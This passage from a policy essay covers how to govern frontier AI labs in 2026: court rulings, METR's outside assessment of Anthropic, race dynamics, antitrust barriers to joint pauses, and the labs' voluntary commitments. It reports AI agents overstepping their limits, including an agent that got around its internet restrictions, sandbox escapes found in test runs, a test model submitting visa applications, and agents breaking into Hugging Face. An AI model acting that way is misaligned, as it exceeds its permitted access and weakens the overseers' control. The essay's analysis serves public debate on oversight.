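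Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove through controlled studies that a new drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. Its members didn't need to understand pharmacology to do this, because they put the burden of proof on the company and paid experts to judge the evidence. Congress regulates aircraft in a similar way through the FAA, although the Boeing case shows that this approach can fail badly when the agency's experts depend on the manufacturer.

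Someone who favors waiting can object that Kelsey knew what to ask for, because scientists in 1960 broadly agreed on how to test a drug on animals and patients. No comparable test can show that an AI model will behave well in use. An AI agency would also have to compete for staff with some of the world's best-paying companies. These are serious problems for any rule that requires a lab to prove its model safe, but they matter less for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where testers can at least measure whether a model gives dangerous help.

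The Supreme Court's June 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* made it harder for Congress to delegate decisions to agencies. A federal agency had required herring boat operators to carry monitors and pay for them, at up to about $710 a day, under a statute that allowed monitors but didn't clearly state who should pay. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may give weight to the agency's view. A law on embedded evaluators should therefore specify who pays them, which is also in dispute.

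At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as her example. She imagined an AI law that would inevitably leave gaps, and asked whether Congress would really want judges to fill them.

*Loper Bright* may give the labs-first position its best legal argument. If agencies can no longer interpret old statutes broadly to cover new technology, Congress has to foresee more when it writes the law, which Johnson thinks it can't do. But under the ruling, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to set "appropriate" testing standards, and judges still give considerable weight to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a particular test detects a danger. Congress therefore needs to be clear about the agency's powers more than about the technology. The FRONTIER Act does this by letting Commerce approve an IVO's methods without specifying them.

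### What METR learned at Anthropic

A recent study of Anthropic indicates how much outsiders can learn about a lab. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff from METR, the research group that had helped investigate OpenAI's accident, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

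The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Their main public evidence was that an index combining scores on many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. When they included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

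Outsiders without this access could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who saw only released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out. He was surprised that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They are among the best-informed people outside the labs, so their mistake supports Johnson's claim that the labs know most.

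But METR also found faults in what Anthropic had told the public. In its public risk report in August, the company described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

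The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

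Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had similar problems. It relied partly on a survey of the company's own staff to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The reviewers accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and would probably have disagreed with it on the report's evidence alone. In both reports, the company with the most knowledge presented its evidence less carefully than its outside readers did.

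METR's access had limits, however. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the acceleration. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had no legal right to insist. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

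Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, shows how much a reader can infer from the published text. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress without faster growth in computing power, she reasons, then algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers need both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, AI must have multiplied the productivity of labor by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine. Because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, the multiplier today may be about ten. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a large conclusion to rest on one published number and several assumptions. The redacted evidence might confirm it or reveal an obstacle, and the public can't tell which.

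Defenders of the labs can point out that Anthropic invited critics in, gave them what METR called "unprecedented access", and let them publish findings that embarrassed it, though no federal law required this. Anthropic made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which people worried about a race should also want to avoid. A law that forced labs to publish such evidence might make everyone less safe.

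### What the law could compel

That defense is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason not to show it to a government in confidence. After METR's report appeared, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full version. On December 4 Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

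Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne acknowledged the case for not publishing commercial secrets but argued that it didn't prevent a company from showing them to a parliamentary committee. Byrne added that the refusal reinforced concerns that labs were putting competition ahead of public safety. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

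Congress could demand more from an American company than Byrne can. A committee of either house can subpoena documents without a new law, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's. A statute could require companies to disclose such information regularly. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

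Securities law has also led Anthropic to disclose information. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, so companies have a strong reason to be accurate.

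Supporters of the labs-first position reply that governments leak secrets. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. A regulator that held the training secrets of five frontier labs would be an even better target. Lab staff who expected a subpoena might also stop writing down their most alarming estimates, and then the labs themselves would know less.

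Congress can reduce both dangers without giving up disclosure. It could require labs to keep certain records, and let officials read the most sensitive ones on the company's premises instead of taking copies. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic in a similar way. Their assessment took about half a year of one person's time, and GAO or CAISI could spare that much staff time if Congress gave them the right to do the same work.

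## Can a lab put safety first while its rivals race?

A lab may know more than anyone else about the dangers of its next model and still build it quickly because it expects a rival to build something similar. Johnson and Sacks both say the labs can slow down whenever they choose. Each lab is free to slow down by itself, but it may fall too far behind its rivals if it does. If several labs agree to slow down together, they may be breaking the law.

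### A race between two labs

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier safety law, describes in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* how competition could shorten safety testing. Company A tests its model for six months. Company B tests for three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. A then tests its next model for three months, and later models for two and then one. Bores accepts that the labs know the best safety practices better than regulators do. He wants a legal minimum so that a lab doesn't lose customers by following them.

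Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. Each number below combines a lab's profits with the value it places on avoiding a disaster.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A earns 12, B earns 12 | A earns 4, B earns 15 |
| **Lab A races** | A earns 15, B earns 4 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

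If lab B slows down, lab A earns 15 by racing and 12 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 10 by racing and 4 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. So both labs race and earn 10 each, although they would have earned 12 each by slowing down together.

A penalty for racing can change this. With a penalty above 3, neither lab gains by going back to racing once both are slowing. But a lab that expects its rival to race will still race unless the penalty is above 6, which makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does.

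If the penalty is between 3 and 6, the result depends on how far the labs trust each other. With a penalty of 4, a lab should slow only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. That threshold is harder to reach with more labs. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil the outcome for everyone else, and each of a lab's four rivals is 90 percent likely to slow. The chance that all four do is about 66 percent, just under the two-thirds needed. Labs must also expect to be caught if they race. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, a penalty of 8 deters no better than a guaranteed penalty of 4.

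Someone who agrees with Johnson can reply that the labs make this choice repeatedly. Each could slow down for as long as the other does, and race forever once the other races. A lab that raced first would gain 3 once and lose 2 in every later round, so it does better to keep slowing down if it gives each round at least 60 percent as much weight as the one before. This requires no law or contract. But it does require that each lab can see what the other is doing, and that neither believes it might win the race outright, since a winner has no later rounds to worry about. A lab that expects AI to start improving itself soon may well believe it could win.

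The example also assumes that slowing down together would help. In his September essay, Amodei says it would have helped little in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the risks from models too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" for such research, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

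This affects how much we should learn from the best-known failure to slow down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with extreme risks, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. That is probably part of the reason, but some labs may have agreed with Amodei that a pause would achieve little.

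### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks competition can also make labs safer, in what he calls a "race to the top". A company can adopt a responsible practice, show that it is commercially possible, and so put pressure on its rivals to copy it. He doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Much of this pressure comes from recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes apply similar pressure, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

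In the two-lab example, a reward for slowing down has the same effect as a penalty for racing. If a good reputation were worth more than 3 to each lab, both could keep slowing together without a law. A leading company may need less encouragement to slow down alone, because it can lose some ground and still be ahead. If slowing while its rival raced earned it 9, rather than the example's 4, a reward slightly above 1 would make slowing the better response.

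This is a serious reply to the claim that a cautious lab always loses ground to its rivals, because few people can do the most advanced AI research and they can choose their employer. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of how his company recruits, and he doesn't name the practices or the rivals. Recruits and customers can also reward a lab only for what they know about, while much of the danger comes from models that a lab is still testing in private. And a rival can copy a published safety report much more easily than a long delay.

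Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. The race to the top works best for the leading company, but a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the field. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and now wants the law to do some of what he once hoped competition would.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

OpenAI stopped some of its most important research twice in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in in July had forced the company to pause training. On August 18, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) described a narrower, two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

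The second pause followed another escape. On September 20 an AI agent that was supposed to look up information got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided never to restart that training run and said it might pause again as its models became more capable.

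OpenAI's pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). It applied only to work inside the company, so customers could still use ChatGPT. OpenAI resumed on October 1, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Johnson and Sacks can fairly cite these pauses. OpenAI stopped valuable work without a federal law requiring it to, and the second time it did so over a less serious incident. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the second lasted only 11 days. They don't show that OpenAI would stop for months because of a danger that had not yet caused an accident. Pausing also presumably put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage because its main rival, Anthropic, was slowing down too. In July and August, Anthropic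 disclosed three escapes of its own, which it found by reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training.

Anthropic's actions were more preventive. In September the company promised to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for the evaluators to track: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Some of the evaluators had started work by November.

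This shows that a lab can open itself to outsiders while its rivals stay closed, probably because letting people watch takes little time away from research and doesn't slow the lab down. The main benefit for the race is that other labs could find out whether Anthropic is keeping its word, but Anthropic learns nothing about them unless they admit evaluators too. The other labs also have to trust the evaluators, and Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, which did the first big assessment.

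The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted at the end of November slightly slows its use of AI to improve AI. If a new generation arrived every four months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 12 percent, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require could lengthen it by as much as half. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the six-week delay to pretraining was mainly to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No particular incident prompted the delay.

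That makes the six-week delay the best evidence that a lab can put safety first while others race, but it is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. If American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as he says, even the leader would lose its place if it alone slowed down for a year. In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic warned in June that if the least cautious companies caught up during a slowdown, it "could leave everyone less safe". Anthropic was willing to pause for longer only if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

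### Why antitrust law gets in the way

An agreement to pause together would solve the problem in the example, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the good they do for competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a court could put a joint pause in this category, since the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

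Labs that agreed to limit competition for the sake of safety might still break antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers said that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

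Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never done business with them. But a lab's lawyers have to consider the risk of years in court and damages of three times the harm. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the other labs, which would pause work on similar models until the developer had found a way to make them safe. Felstead considers this fairly safe legally if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and much riskier if the labs promise each other that they will. A pause is more likely to work if it includes firm promises, inspections and consequences for cheating, but all of these help a prosecutor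 prove that there was an agreement.

| What the labs do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| One lab pauses by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Labs share safety research or test each other's models | Probably lawful if it doesn't limit what they sell |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test would still hold back the others |
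| Labs promise each other to stop training or releasing models | Possibly illegal per se |

Labs can therefore already do a good deal together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation that concentrated on models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests they may have done so because they feared that regulators would object to sharing unreleased ones. Federal law applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research projects and limits damages to the actual harm, but these protections don't cover agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law also gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers research about AI models.

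Uncertainty about antitrust law can itself deter companies from cooperating. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they asked for public comment on new ones. A lab can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. A favorable answer would reassure the lab, but it wouldn't stop a state or a private company from suing.

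Regulators may object even to companies that volunteer for stricter rules. In 2019, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet tougher emissions limits than the federal government was planning. It closed the investigation early the next year without bringing a case.

This helps explain why Amodei wants government support for some kinds of coordination. If Congress ordered the labs to stop at a certain level of capability, a lab that obeyed would be following the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls such a statute the cleanest solution, though in June he saw no sign that one was coming.

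The labs can also ask for that statute together. Since a 1961 case about railroads, the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law doesn't prevent competitors from jointly lobbying the government, even for a law that would harm their rivals. So OpenAI and Anthropic probably took less legal risk by asking Congress for limits than they would by following Sacks's advice to agree between themselves.

### The case against an exemption

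Sacks, who suspects the labs of wanting a cartel, also thinks market pressure already gives them reasons to be careful. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also rejects an exemption, calling the labs' request for one "a ruse". Hanley and Rao would organize safety talks between the labs, but only "until real leadership arrives in Washington", which suggests they want more from the government than Sacks does.

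In the 1950s the big American carmakers began a joint program to develop pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using it to delay the controls, by agreeing that no company would get ahead of the others. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. Labs could similarly misuse an AI pause to keep prices up or hold back a newcomer, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason.

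Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He would amend the law on joint research to allow limits on output only when they respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model. The process would have to be public, temporary and open to review by someone outside the labs. This answers most of the cartel objection, but it depends on a reviewer who understands the models well enough to know when the danger has passed.

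Sacks would presumably reject even this. If Congress should neither set limits nor let the labs agree on them, the only slowdowns left are those each lab is willing to make alone. In 2026 these lasted from 11 days to about six weeks.

### OpenAI and Anthropic discuss a limit on capabilities

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way for labs to slow down without promising each other anything. Each lab would adopt "common limits" on how capable its models could become, and would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if choosing between 10 equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the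 logarithm of this number, called the loss.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on November 30, hours after Amodei published his second essay. Their essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

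The essay implicitly answers Johnson. Altman and Brockman said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that without shared rules cautious labs would fall behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check the labs, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Parekh contrasts this with Amodei's plan, in which a government agency could stop a training run. In the two-lab example, Altman and Brockman described a joint slowdown but no penalty for leaving it.

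Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures OpenAI had published but saw problems with using them as a limit. Labs divide text into pieces in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. By this measure, OpenAI's models also hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from training after pretraining. He called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why it thought the measure was poor.

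On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He praised Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. This was a small race to the top, in which OpenAI disclosed something valuable and Anthropic followed within about two weeks. However, a lab gives up much less by disclosing such figures than it would by delaying.

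*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives three drawbacks that Kaplan saw in a limit based on loss. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the overall capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

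A lab could also easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

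Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Four measures would be harder to cheat than one, but they would also give the labs more to argue about, since a model might pass on three and fail on the fourth.

Pachocki's plan avoids some of the antitrust risk because each lab would decide on its own to adopt the limits. If Kaplan and OpenAI went from sharing measurements to promising each other not to train past a certain score, they would be close to the kind of agreement Felstead thinks a court might condemn.

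## Have the labs kept their voluntary commitments?

A capability limit that each lab adopts for itself would be another voluntary commitment, and the labs have made many since 2023. They have mostly kept their promises to test models and publish safety policies. Their record is worse on promises that would have made them stop or wait. The Accord, the newest set of promises, comes closest to putting the labs-first position in writing, because it leaves nearly every safety decision to the companies that signed it.

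### What the companies agreed to in the Accord

Six companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

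The Accord has four layers of controls and audits. It had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Layer | What each company promises | Dates agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop them from hacking other systems | A roadmap by December 31, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
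| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | By December 31 |
| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hired by December 31 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the teams and hear from both sets of auditors | A first review meeting by January 31, as an aim |

The design resembles the way public companies check their accounts. Managers keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits them, and a committee of independent directors hears from all three. After Enron collapsed, Congress made much of this compulsory in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act also created a body to inspect audit firms and set a prison term of up to 20 years for executives who willfully certify false financial reports. The Accord has similar auditors and committees, but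 it has no body to inspect the auditors and no comparable penalties.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Accord also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), so each lab can pick its own. Critics of the FRONTIER Act already worry that a lab would choose a lenient IVO, even though IVOs, unlike the Accord's auditors, would need a government license. The Accord's auditors report to the board committee and have no duty to tell the public what they find, so a lab could do badly in its audit without its customers finding out.

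The Accord leaves room for later laws or regulations, but the companies committed to the four layers whether or not any follow. It sets no date or condition for moving from promises to law. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Amodei used much the same words. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force, but it had not done so by early December.

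### The Accord's first two months

In October the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, took over the follow-up to the Accord. Its first case involved Anthropic, one of the signatories. A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, and the task force told AI companies to report and fix any such behavior at once. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would "not be tolerated".

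They had no new rule to back up the warning, and Bloomberg reported that they did not discuss making one at their first official meeting, on October 15. But a lab could hardly ignore them, because the same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June.

The task force also has 120 days from the meeting, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). That would fill part of the gap in the Accord, though the warnings would go to officials and not to the public. The task force also asked the president's science advisers, presumably the council that Sacks chairs, for a report on AI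 risk.

The dates agreed in December were the first real addition to the companies' promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as reporting that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does, because people can see when a company misses a deadline. But the companies will, oddly, hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards to audit against, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

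None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so nobody could yet tell whether the companies would meet them. Some signatories had already done more than the Accord requires. Anthropic, for example, had embedded evaluators at work by November, but its promise to admit them predated the Accord by more than two weeks. It is hard to name anything a lab did in those two months only because it had signed.

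### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

There is better evidence about earlier promises that companies made to the White House. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. All of them promised to test models before release, with help from outsiders, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, let outsiders report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The remaining commitments were to report publicly what their models can and can't do, study AI's risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

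The companies meant these promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Three years later Congress had passed no such regulation for frontier models, so these temporary promises had become the main federal policy.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies on the eight commitments. They used a detailed scoring guide and gave credit for what they could confirm from public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

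These scores probably understate what the companies did, since a company can protect its model weights well and have good reasons not to disclose how. The average also includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which don't build frontier models and for which some of the promises made little sense. Someone who favors voluntary promises could fairly say that 83 percent is a good result for a company that faced no penalty for scoring zero.

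On the other hand, the scores may overstate how much the promises changed what companies did. The study measures whether companies did what they had promised, and can't show that they did it because of the promise. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do this kind of testing.

The weakest scores also matter more than the average suggests. Stolen weights would let a thief run a model without the lab's safeguards, so the promise to secure them was one of the most important on the list, and the public had almost no means of checking it. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form others can verify. The Accord, signed a year later, doesn't require this.

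OpenAI had the best score, and OpenAI's agents caused the best-known accident of 2026. There is no contradiction here. The 2023 commitments dealt mainly with what a company does before it releases a model, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing. A lab can keep nearly all its promises and still have a serious accident if the promises cover the wrong things. (The same is true of laws.)

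### Promises that labs changed or dropped

Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had listed the safeguards required at each level of model capability and committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put them in place in time. The new version removed that commitment. Anthropic now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to consider delaying a model if it is ahead of its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

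Kaplan told Time magazine that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic alone to stop. He said that it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave three other reasons when it published the policy. Tests were too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous level. No company could manage some of the safeguards for the highest levels by itself. And governments had not acted, in a political climate hostile to regulation.

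That last reason is awkward for the labs-first position. Johnson wants Congress to wait while the labs take responsibility, but a lab that had taken more responsibility than most gave it up partly because the government had not acted.

In fairness, Anthropic was open about replacing its promise to stop, and leaving in place a promise it no longer believed in would have misled people. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and, every few months, a risk report, neither of which it had to do before. It has published the risk reports, and METR found fault with them. Outsiders had less opportunity for such criticism under the old policy. Still, Anthropic removed its strictest promise at about the time when keeping it might have started to hurt the company.

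OpenAI's record is similar. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work on controlling AI more capable than people. In May 2024 it dissolved the team after both its leaders left, and Fortune, citing people familiar with the work, reported that the team had never received close to that share. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Thomas sees the change as a response to competition, and both explanations could be right.

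That same month OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed and announce publicly that it was relaxing the requirements. OpenAI is at least open about the competitive pressure it faces. But if every lab adopted such a clause, the least careful lab would have considerable influence over the others' standards.

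Other labs missed deadlines. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Most of the leading American labs published a policy in time. xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available several weeks before it published a safety report on it. Sixty British legislators later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, but Google said it was honoring them.

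Labs have kept some promises even in doubtful cases, when nobody outside could have proved them wrong for doing less. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It had not shown that the model was that dangerous, but it turned on the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models that were. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions under its own rules with ChatGPT Agent.

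In both cases the lab could add the safeguard and still release the model. A filter that blocks some biology questions annoys a few customers, but it doesn't let a rival get months ahead.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry already had a bad reputation and feared new laws. In the late 1980s its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required every member to join a program called Responsible Care. Members agreed to principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals and talking to people living near their plants. The association did not use outside inspectors at first, and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

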